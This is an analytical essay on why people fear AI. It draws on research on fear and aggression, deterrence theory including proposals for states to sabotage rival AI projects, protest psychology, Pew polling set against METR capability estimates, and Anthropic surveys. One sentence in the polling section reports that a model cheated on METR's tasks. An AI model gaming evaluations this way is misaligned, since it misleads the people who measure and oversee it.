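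Fear can motivate people to attack as well as to avoid. Spanovic, Lickel and colleagues (2010) surveyed Serbian students about two neighbouring peoples. In Belgrade, where the conflict with Albanians was continuing, students who were more afraid of Albanians were more motivated to attack them. In Banja Luka, in Bosnia, where the conflict with Bosniaks had ended, students who were more afraid of Bosniaks were less motivated to attack them. The results differed possibly because people in an ongoing conflict cannot get away from the other side. AI is also hard to avoid for someone whose employer, bank and children's school all use it.

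Fear and anger also direct people's attention to different times. In *Temporal focus, emotions, and support for intergroup aggression* (Lickel, Kelber and Denson, 2019), participants thought more about the future when made afraid of terrorism against the United States, and more about the past when made angry about it. An angry attacker may want to punish an old wrong, whereas a frightened one is more likely to be trying to prevent a future harm. Theories of war describe the frightened attacker's reasoning precisely.

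### Preemption: striking for fear of being struck

During the Cold War, when each superpower worried about a surprise nuclear attack by the other, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational opponents could end up fighting only because each feared the other's fear. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he gives the example of a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot out of the same fear.

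A simple game shows when striking first is the better choice. Two sides choose at the same time whether to hold or strike. The table shows the results for one side, where higher numbers are better, and the same numbers apply to the other side.

| | The other side holds | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 10 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 6 | 3 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. A side that is sure the other will hold does better by holding too, getting 10 instead of 6, but if it is sure the other will strike, it does better by striking, getting 3 instead of 0. If it is unsure, let *p* be the probability that the other side strikes. Holding is then worth 10 − 10*p* on average and striking 6 − 3*p*, so striking is better once *p* passes 4/7, or about 57%.

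Now suppose one side comes to believe the other is so strong that being attacked while holding would be a disaster, worth −6 instead of 0. Holding is now worth 10 − 16*p*, and striking is better once *p* passes 4/13, or about 31%. A side that put the risk of attack at 40% would have held before but will now strike, because it thinks the other side could do more damage. A rise in perceived capability can therefore be enough to cause an attack, even if nobody thinks the opponent has become more hostile.

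The same numbers can illustrate how each side's fear adds to the other's. Suppose that both sides face the −6, and that one sees a 20% chance that its opponent is an aggressor who will strike whatever happens. That risk is below 31%, so it alone would not lead the side to strike. But the side also sees a 15% chance that its opponent is merely nervous and would strike at even a 20% risk of being attacked. The total risk is then 35%, so a side that is neither aggressive nor unusually nervous should strike. If both sides reason this way, they may fight although neither is an aggressor.

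The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that such situations are less dangerous when an attack does little harm to a side that holds back, when defence is easier than attack, and when each side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. The numbers in the game are assumptions, but people do seem to respond to such incentives. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports that fear, but not spite, led players to attack in a laboratory version of the game.

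### Prevention: striking before the other side grows stronger

A side may launch a preventive attack because it expects to be in a weaker position later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Suppose a side could win 60% of what is in dispute by fighting today, but its losses in the fight would be equivalent to 10%. Fighting is then worth 50%. If the side expects to get only 40% once its rival has grown stronger, it is better off fighting now, but if it expects to get 55%, it is better off waiting, even though it is still losing ground. The two cases differ only in the side's forecast, and it is better off fighting only if it expects to lose more ground by waiting than it would lose in the fight.

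Forecasts are uncertain, and a small change in one can change whether a side should fight. A side that cannot tell whether to expect 40% or 55% should fight if it thinks the worse forecast has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. A signal event that raised its estimate of that chance from 30% to 40% would therefore justify fighting, even if the rival had gained no new capability.

Two sides in a conflict can often both gain by settling, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. If it destroys a fifth, with each side losing 10%, a lasting split of 55% to 45% would leave both better off. The political scientist James Fearon argued that they may still fail to agree because the rising side cannot commit to keeping the deal. It can promise its rival 55% today, but nothing stops it from demanding more once it is stronger. Robert Powell, another political scientist,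 later argued that this problem leads to war when power shifts so far and so fast that no concession in the meantime can make up for the shift. Promises of restraint are therefore least credible during rapid change, when they are most needed. For the same reason, a worker might doubt that a company will keep sharing the gains from automation after it no longer needs her.

### Sabotage between states

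Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the logic of prevention to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, but in this standoff they threaten to attack before a rival's project succeeds.

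Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three steps and gives each a probability, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence (70%). The second is that China would then delay US development by at least six months, through cyberattacks, covert sabotage or more violent means (60%). The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%). These probabilities are one analyst's judgments. Multiplying them gives about 25%, which assumes that the steps are largely independent.

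Fearon's problem applies here too. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage, although the country could perhaps build limits into its AI models. China also has no obvious moment to act, because a rival can add computing power gradually. Delaney notes that vague threats can still deter, as when Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft.

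The objection most relevant to public fear of AI is that governments can misjudge a rival's capability. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that governments can count a rival's chips and data centres but cannot easily see its progress in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading US models, and senior US officials said it surprised them. Spies can also overestimate a rival, as US analysts did when they feared a "missile gap" in the 1950s. A government might see its rival stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence.

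Such uncertainty can turn a preventive motive into a preemptive one. Each government knows that the other may attack if it suspects a breakthrough, so each has a reason to attack first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal by arguing that states would be inclined to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this inclination into deterrence. On either view, the trigger for an attack would be one government's estimate of another's capability, which could be badly wrong.

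### Injustice, efficacy and identity

Unlike a state, a citizen who dislikes AI usually can't hope to change the balance of power alone, so theories of protest have to explain why anyone takes part. The social psychologist Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues give three causes. People who think their group has suffered an injustice become angry, and anger moves them to act. Separately, people act if they believe the group can succeed, a belief psychologists call **efficacy**. The third cause, identification with the group, strengthens both the anger and the sense of efficacy.

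Mackie and Smith describe a test with Chinese university students, who read about higher school fees and dirty cafeterias. Unfairness made them angry, and anger and a sense of efficacy each increased their intention to protest. Anger alone was enough for protests that demanded little of them, but anger and efficacy together predicted willingness to join more demanding ones.

Identity helps to explain why people get angry about harm they have not suffered themselves. In another study that Mackie and Smith cite, Danish Muslims who had never lived under foreign occupation were angrier about the occupation of Muslim countries than those who had. The same may be true of opposition to data centres. Most opponents in the Milltown Partners poll did not live near one, but they could be angry on behalf of residents they see as people like themselves.

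These causes explain protest, most of which is lawful. In 2011, Nicole Tausch and colleagues asked whether the same causes explain violence. They surveyed Muslims in India, Muslims in Britain, and German students who opposed tuition fees. Anger and the belief that lawful action works were both associated mainly with support for lawful action. People who felt contempt for the other side, or who had little faith in their group's ability to change things, were more supportive of violence or other action outside accepted limits. (Mackie and Smith describe the emotion in the German study as disgust.) An angry person usually wants the other side to behave differently, and so has some reason to keep talking to it. A person who feels contempt has given up on the other side, and one who thinks ordinary protest is useless has less to lose by abandoning it.

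This seems to contradict the finding that people who think their group is strong are more inclined to attack, but the two results may concern different decisions. Believing that their group is strong affects whether members act at all, while believing that lawful means have failed affects which methods the most committed members choose. A movement whose members lose hope could therefore shrink and become more violent at the same time.

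Beliefs about whether opponents can change also matter. Mackie and Smith report a study of Israeli protests. Among people who identified strongly with their group, those who believed that groups can change tended towards anger and lawful protest, while those who believed that they never change tended towards hatred and more extreme action.

If these patterns hold for AI, telling people that nothing can stop it may do harm, because some will conclude that lawful protest is useless. The grievance explanation predicts this, but perceived capability could also contribute. People may think resistance is hopeless because they think the systems and the companies behind them are so powerful. However, the surveys measured only support and intentions, and most people who tell a researcher that violence is justified never commit any.

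### One person's threshold

Whether violence spreads can depend on details that no survey would detect. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

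If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, somebody would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, and the riot would end with one person. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. Yet a newspaper would probably describe one as a violent mob and the other as a peaceful crowd with a single troublemaker.

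Conversely, if something makes one person in the second crowd slightly bolder, lowering their threshold from 2 to 1, a riot of one becomes a riot of 100. A minor event, such as a demonstration of a slightly better AI system, could in principle have this effect, but in most crowds it would not. This resembles Schelling's multiplying fears, in which nervous parties react to aggressive ones and ordinary parties react to both.

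Granovetter's model is better at explaining why riots are hard to predict than at predicting them, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. It also assumes that people can see what others are doing. Someone who plans an arson attack alone has no crowd to watch, although news of earlier attacks may have the same effect. The Indianapolis shooting, with many opponents and one attacker, looks like the second crowd, but the other opponents might not have joined in however many people attacked.

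### Whether AI can be an opponent

Most of these theories describe conflict between people, and AI is not a social group. A language model has no honour or territory to lose, and nobody can deter it by threatening to retaliate. It is also odd to be angry with a program for being good at translation.

The usual reply is that the opponent can be a person or an institution instead of the machine. Governments would try to deter other governments, and residents can resent a company that builds a data centre or an official who approves it. A threat can also come from something other than a group. *Threat, Kinds and Effects of*, a reference chapter, includes threats from abstract sources such as economic insecurity and climate change.

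A threat that comes from no group can still affect how people treat one another. Meleady and Hodson surveyed 912 British adults in February 2021, early in the COVID-19 vaccination programme, and 738 of them again about two months later. Over that time people became less anxious about the virus and less inclined to avoid immigrants, and those whose anxiety fell most tended to show a larger change in avoidance. Their prejudice against immigrants did not fall. The result lends some support to the idea that fear of AI could affect how people treat others who had no part in making it. But keeping a distance is a natural response to an infection, the study could not establish cause, and it measured avoidance rather than attack.

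The reply works better for some of the theories than for others. Accounts of threat, anger and contempt carry over easily if people find somebody to hold responsible. Preemption, which fits states, hardly fits a citizen and an AI company, since few people expect the company to attack them soon. Prevention comes closer, because many people do expect AI companies to grow more powerful. However, a preventive attack makes sense only if it would change the balance of power, and one person with a gun or a can of petrol can barely slow an industry with data centres on several continents. Someone who attacks it anyway must overestimate the effect, hope that others will follow, or want to punish the people responsible whether or not it changes anything.

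## Opinion polls over time compared with measured AI capability

Perceived strength plays a large role in theories of threat and conflict, but these theories do not cover whether public perception of AI keeps up with its actual capability. If growing capability drives fear, Americans should be far more worried now than in 2021, because AI systems have improved enormously since then. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked Americans how they feel about AI six times over that period.

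### One jump, then a plateau

Pew Research Center has asked in six surveys whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the answers from all six. The latest surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Pew recruits its panel at random, so people can't sign themselves up. In 2021 the question opened with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew has used the present wording since December 2022.

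METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, is the most useful measure of AI capability over time to compare with these answers. The table pairs each survey with a leading model released before it.

| Pew survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | none (extrapolated) | about 7 seconds |
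| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | models around ChatGPT's launch | about 30 seconds |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | GPT-4o | 5 minutes |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | o3 | 2 hours |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The estimates for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that reproduces METR's data. The estimates in the first two rows are much rougher. The 30 seconds comes from AI Directory, a website that summarises METR's chart. The 7 seconds assumes that capability had been doubling every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025. GPT-4o may not have been the best model in the summer it represents, in which case the table puts some of the progress a year too late.

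Public concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Since then it has stayed between 50% and 52%, while the time horizon of AI models has grown about 200-fold. The largest measured jump in the time horizon, from 5 minutes to 2 hours, came in a year when concern fell by one point, which is within the margin of error.

Concern rose by 14 points while the time horizon doubled a little under three times, or about five points per doubling. The time horizon then doubled almost eight more times. If concern had kept rising at the same rate per doubling, about 90% of Americans would have been more concerned than excited by June 2026. Progress did not slow down after 2023. METR puts the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

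The contrast remains despite the uncertainty in METR's estimates. Its January 2026 revision, which expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered the one for an early GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 hours to 60.6. Even so, the bottom of that range is about 46 times the top of the range for GPT-4.

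The measurement starts to become unreliable at the longest time horizons. Metavert lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at about 17 hours, but only five of METR's tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. In the same week as Pew's June 2026 survey, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

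Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, also rose steeply. Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, a month before Pew's fifth survey. By November 2026, five months after Pew's sixth survey, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. These scores only roughly match the last year of the Pew series in time, and they don't cover 2023. They still make it unlikely that the recent gains are limited to METR's software tasks.

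### What changed in 2023

Pew changed the wording one survey before the jump, so that change can't explain it. Pew's December 2022 survey began about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch and found concern only one point higher than in 2021. The jump came over the following seven or eight months.

In July 2023, 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT and 27% had heard nothing about it, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Even if all of those users were more concerned than excited about AI, most of the people who felt that way that summer must have formed their view without using ChatGPT. They could have heard about it from friends, at work or in the news, where warnings about AI became more frequent after ChatGPT's release.

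This only partly favours the perception explanation, because the systems in the news had improved. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon about seven times as long as the best figure for late 2022. A person who never used it could still have learned, correctly, that machines could now write essays and computer code. The surveys can't separate the effects of better machines and more talk about them, because both came between the same two polls.

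How much people hear about AI does not fully explain the trend in concern either. The share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in the summer of 2023, then to 40%, 47% and 48% in February 2026. Concern jumped during the first seven points of that increase but did not rise further during the other 15. If attention matters, it seems to matter most when people first have to form an opinion.

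Most of the newly concerned appear to have previously felt equally concerned and excited. That group shrank by ten points between the two surveys, while the group that felt more excited than concerned shrank by five. These are net changes, so some people may have moved in the opposite direction.

### Why the share could level off

The percentage of people who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI can stay flat while their fear grows, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 gives the same answer both times. When surveys ask about intensity, some people do report strong negative feeling. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites an Ipsos survey from October 2026 in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". But a single survey can't show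 whether that 17% has grown.

A less plausible explanation is that the share stopped rising because it was near its maximum. Suppose that people's levels of worry follow a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain threshold answers "more concerned". The rise from 38% to 52% then corresponds to a shift in worry of a little over a third of a standard deviation, and a second shift of the same size would have taken the share to about 66%. The share is most sensitive to a general change in worry when it is near 50%, because that is when the most people are close to the threshold. However, if opinion doesn't follow a bell curve and has instead split into a worried camp and a relaxed one, with few people in between, a large increase in worry within the first camp would hardly change the share.

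Overall concern can also stay level because groups move in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026, but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups had access to the same models, so a simple link between capability and concern would not easily explain both changes.

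Another possible explanation is that people already expected the progress. The bookkeeper who raised her estimate of losing her job after one demonstration would have no reason to raise it again if the next system was about as good as she expected. Similarly, if Americans concluded in 2023 that AI would improve quickly, and it did, their concern could reasonably stay the same. If so, fear follows expected capability and should rise again only when progress is faster than people expected. The Pew question can't test this because it doesn't measure what people expect.

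Alternatively, people may not have noticed the gain in capability. METR tests agents on long technical tasks, which most people don't associate with AI. When Pew asked Americans in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may barely notice the difference between a 5-minute and a 12-hour time horizon. ChatGPT's release was easy to notice, even though the measured gain was smaller.

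One weakness of this explanation is that many people have become regular users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of adults used AI chatbots, compared with 33% who had ever used one in 2024. The questions differ slightly, but the newer one is if anything stricter. About half of adults therefore had some chance to see the improvement for themselves, at least in conversation.

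### The worries that did rise

Answers to some of Pew's other questions show worry still rising rather than levelling off. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) draws on an October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults. A larger share than before said that AI was moving too fast, and negative expectations about its effect on the environment and on school education had risen sharply.

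These worries depend on capability to very different degrees. Job losses depend on it most directly, since an employer can't hand over work that a machine can't do. The jobs question is also the closest the Pew surveys come to measuring perceived capability, and the answers moved in the direction that the capability explanation predicts. But they rose by only seven points, while the time horizon grew more than a hundredfold in the same period. The question also measures what people expect, and someone may expect fewer jobs without being afraid, for instance because she is about to retire.

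People who say AI is moving too fast may mean that the models are improving too quickly, or that companies are putting them into schools, offices and telephones before anyone has agreed to it, so this belief may not be a response to capability. In February 2026, Pew found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September AP-NORC poll that found 64%. That poll asked specifically about development in the United States, so the similar figures can't show that opinion stayed the same between the two polls. Pew's own October survey, which found a rise, is better evidence of how opinion changed.

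Concern about AI in schools depends on capability only in that a chatbot must be good enough to do a pupil's homework. Chatbots reached that point some time ago, and an agent that can work on software for 12 hours adds little to the problem. The bigger change since then has been in how many people use chatbots.

AI capability affects environmental concern and local opposition to data centres only indirectly, through investment. Environmental concern rose sharply in 2026, which fits the grievance explanation better than the other two, although news coverage of data centres may have contributed.

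Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found Americans split on whether AI would improve or worsen patients' outcomes, and young adults more pessimistic than in 2022. Sixty percent of people were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30 percent were comfortable. If AI is getting better at medicine, people who notice should expect patients to benefit, so rising capability does not seem to explain these views. Respondents may doubt that AI is good at medicine, or they may believe it is and still distrust the insurers and hospitals that would use it.

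The share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in August 2024 to 67% in February 2026. Some of that rise probably reflects party politics. Gottfried and colleagues note that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans, a reversal that followed a change of president. Distrust of companies to develop and use AI responsibly, however, was 59% in both surveys. If resentment of AI companies caused the worsening mood of 2026, it either began after February or took a form that this question doesn't measure.

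### Other polls as a check

Pew's series may reflect its methods, most obviously its middle option, which 37% of respondents chose in 2026. Roser compared five surveys from that year, all with randomly recruited samples, and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. The negative share is close to Pew's 52%, but the positive share is nearly four times Pew's 9%. Many people in Pew's middle group may therefore lean towards optimism when a pollster makes them choose. The comparison is loose because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel more concerned than excited about it.

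Roser's five surveys confirm the level of concern in 2026, but they don't show how it changed over time, which requires polls that repeat a question. In a February YouGov (2026) poll, 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs available, with no significant change since September 2025. Annenberg's two surveys also found no clear change between the spring and summer of 2026 in the share who expected AI to affect the country badly. Both results are consistent with the plateau.

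Neither comparison is a strong check. Pew's jobs figure rose by seven points in 22 months, or about 1.6 points every five months. An ordinary poll is too small to detect a change of that size, so YouGov could have missed the trend that Pew found. YouGov also uses an online panel that people choose to join, a method Roser excluded because it can give badly biased results. Both comparisons begin after 2024, so the Pew series is the only evidence here for the 2023 jump.

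Concern about AI differs between countries, even though much the same models are on sale in many of them. Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, reports that in the median of 25 countries 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally both and 16% were more excited. In the United States, 50% were more concerned in June 2025. Measured capability can't explain a gap between countries with access to the same systems, though people in some of them use AI much less. Opinion abroad is closer to American opinion on work. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality across 37 countries, alongside a mixture of concern and excitement about AI in general.

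### What two short series cannot show

The five Pew surveys from December 2022 onwards give little support to the idea that fear follows capability. The correlation between the concerned share and the time horizon is 0.64 if the time horizon is counted in doublings, but 0.35 if it is counted in minutes. Nearly all of the apparent relationship comes from the December 2022 survey, whose matching capability estimate is also one of the weakest in the table. Without that survey, the correlation using doublings is −0.07.

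Five points are also too few to support a conclusion. Two unrelated sets of five random numbers would show a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. Two series that each drift in one direction are even more likely to correlate strongly. Across all six surveys, concern has a correlation of 0.82 with the calendar year, so it will correlate well with anything else that rose steadily after 2021, such as the number of smartwatches.

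A stronger correlation still wouldn't identify the cause. Capability, investment, news coverage, chatbot use and data centre construction all increased over the same period, and annual surveys are too far apart to show which rose first. A weak correlation doesn't rule out capability as a cause either. Fear might respond to capability after several years, or only when a system crosses a threshold people care about, and a simple correlation would miss both patterns.

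The plateau therefore counts against the claim that general concern rises in step with what AI systems can do. It is compatible with a weaker claim, that a visible gain in capability set off the jump in 2023 and that people expected later gains or didn't notice them. The Pew series records only how worried people are. To distinguish between the two claims, pollsters would also have to ask what people think AI can do, and put both questions to the same people before and after a major release.

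## Who fears AI, and where their beliefs about it come from

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked the public and its own staff what AI can do now and what they expect it to do within a few years.

### How accurate the public's beliefs are

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll. Both groups said when they thought AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The question was only about technical ability, not about whether any firm would use AI for the task.

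The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now but very different expectations. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 39% of US adults and 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff, compared with 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

The two groups' agreement about today's AI doesn't prove that either is right, because staff may overrate their own product. But staff use these systems every day, so if the public greatly overestimated what AI can do now, the two groups should have disagreed. Individuals' estimates could still be far too high or too low, because such errors can cancel out in an average.

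*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes some limits of the comparison. Morning Consult's respondents had signed up to an online panel, so the survey missed adults who don't use the internet. Between 12% and 21% of respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. Counting them would probably lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff couldn't answer "don't know", though they could skip questions. Forecasts of this kind may also be unstable. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

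An earlier survey also suggests that many Americans think highly of current AI systems. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. In questions about 14 workplace tasks, 75% rated AI at least as good as humans at research, and 44% said the same of service and support. Such answers are hard to call right or wrong because "research" can mean anything from finding a phone number to running a clinical trial.

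Some people may underestimate AI because of what they believe about minds. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024, asking whether AI would need subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from its own point of view, to match humans at particular tasks. Most of the public thought an AI therapist, judge or author of complex books would need it. There was no task for which most researchers thought so.

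The public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was only 5%. Someone who believes that AI lacks subjective experience, and that matching a human therapist requires it, should conclude that no current system could match one, however well it did on tests. The survey had no question about what AI could do at the time, so it shows how people might come to underestimate AI but doesn't measure how many do.

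Experts and the public sometimes agree about the future. In the same survey, both groups gave 2050 as the median year by which AI had an even chance of having subjective experience. But they can agree about facts and still disagree about values. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the German survey of 71 possible developments, experts saw less risk than the public and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a development's overall value. An expert and a layperson could therefore agree on how likely, risky and useful an AI judge would be, and still disagree about whether having one would be good.

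### Why fear may depend on the forecast

Suppose two payroll clerks both think AI can do a fifth of their work today. One expects it to stay at a fifth, and the other expects it to reach four-fifths by 2030. They agree about current AI, but only the second has much reason to worry about her job.

In the August surveys, Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this relationship was very similar among staff and the public. The two groups seem to have much the same idea of how automation affects jobs, but they differ in how much of their own work they expect AI to be able to do. Employed members of the public expected AI to be able to do an average of 28% of their working hours by 2030, and staff expected 75%.

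YouGov's survey is a more direct example of fear about something that has not happened yet. Fifty-six percent of Americans worried about "cognitive dependency", in which reliance on AI leaves people unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of them said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of people who weren't worried. Most of the worried group were therefore not describing their own dependence. Some may have been thinking of other people, such as their children.

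However, a forecast of rapid progress mainly frightens people who expect to lose from it. Pew Research Center (2025) found AI experts far more positive than the public about AI, including its effect on jobs. Discussing these results with the podcaster Wiblin, Eileen Yam of Pew said that 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts. Experts may know something reassuring, or they may expect to benefit from AI.

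### Workers whose tasks AI can already do

If fear follows capability, it should be strongest among people whose work AI does well. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) tested this using written interviews that an AI conducted with Claude users in December 2025. The company compared each person's worries with their occupation's "observed exposure", the percentage of its tasks for which people use Claude. Software engineers have high exposure and primary school teachers have much less.

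The share of people who said AI was replacing their role, or soon would, rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in exposure. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. One software engineer said they were "pretty much 24/7 concerned" about losing their job.

The study also found that among users whose work speed had stayed the same or increased with AI, worry rose steadily with the size of the speedup. People who finish their work much faster have good reason to wonder whether their employer will need as many workers. This finding supports the capability explanation better than a national poll can, because these users had seen what AI could do with their own tasks. News coverage alone would not easily explain why, among users of the same product, those who gained the most time worried more.

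But users whom AI had slowed down were also unusually worried. Some were artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help them but expected its spread into creative fields to make work harder to find. They may have thought clients would accept worse work if it was cheaper. If so, their fear depended on whether AI could produce work good enough to sell, rather than on how well it could help a skilled artist.

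Early-career users worried much more than senior ones. Hiring data partly supports their fear. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports that since 2024 employers have hired fewer workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own hiring has also shifted away from junior technical staff. Neither finding proves that AI caused the change, but young workers' worry need not come from misjudging AI.

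The results are less certain because the interviews were open-ended and Anthropic never asked most of the relevant questions directly. Claude inferred people's occupations, speedups and worries from what they happened to write, and could have got some of them wrong. Exposure also measures use, which depends on employers' rules and workers' habits as well as on capability. According to The Decoder, language models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but people used Claude for only 33%.

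### Why regular users are often calmer

In national surveys, the people who use AI most are less afraid of it than those who don't use it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing AI at work made people afraid. In the YouGov survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. Annenberg also found that heavy users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country.

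Using AI may reassure people by teaching them what it does badly, or by giving them skills that protect their jobs. Alternatively, worried people may avoid AI. Suppose that 660 people in a group of 1,000 are worried, and that 15% of the worried and 25% of the others take up AI for daily work. That makes 99 worried users and 85 unworried ones, so 54% of users are worried, compared with 69% of everyone else. These percentages almost match the survey's, even though using AI changed nobody's mind in the example.

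The two findings are also compatible because they come from comparing different people. Someone who uses Claude every day may worry less than a neighbour who has never tried AI, but more than a colleague who uses it too but whose work has hardly changed. To find both differences, a study has to include non-users and also compare users with one another.

In 2026 Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. People who most often handed over whole tasks reported that AI could do a larger share of their work, but they were also the most optimistic about its effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding another job over the next year. This suggests that fear does not depend on perceived capability alone.

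They may have been enthusiasts from the start, although the result hardly changed when the company accounted for how long people had used Claude. Some may also have stood to profit, since managers made up 23% of the sample and may keep the savings when they delegate work to AI. Only 12% of the sample were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. The same pattern might not appear among care workers or lorry drivers.

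Users also worried less about themselves than about others. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and 38% of those (about 4% of the whole sample) gave AI as a reason. But over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job. People who feel fairly safe themselves may therefore express a lot of worry in polls about jobs in general.

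Knowledge has no consistent effect either. In the YouGov survey, worry about job loss was nearly 10 points higher among Americans with postgraduate degrees than among those who had not studied beyond high school, perhaps because AI is better at the kind of work graduates do. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI was riskier, and two others in which people with more technical competence, or computer science students, trusted AI more. The results may differ because knowing about AI can mean knowing how to use it or having read about what it might do to one's profession.

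### What Americans fear, and whom they trust

YouGov showed people 20 possible harms and asked how worried they were about each. The most common fears were:

- job loss (64%)
- cognitive dependency (56%)
- misinformation (52%)

Job loss was the most common worry among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state. Criminal use and surveillance also ranked high, and people worried more about these misuses than about AI "going rogue". For all but three of the harms, most people said they were not worried, but at least a quarter worried about each one.

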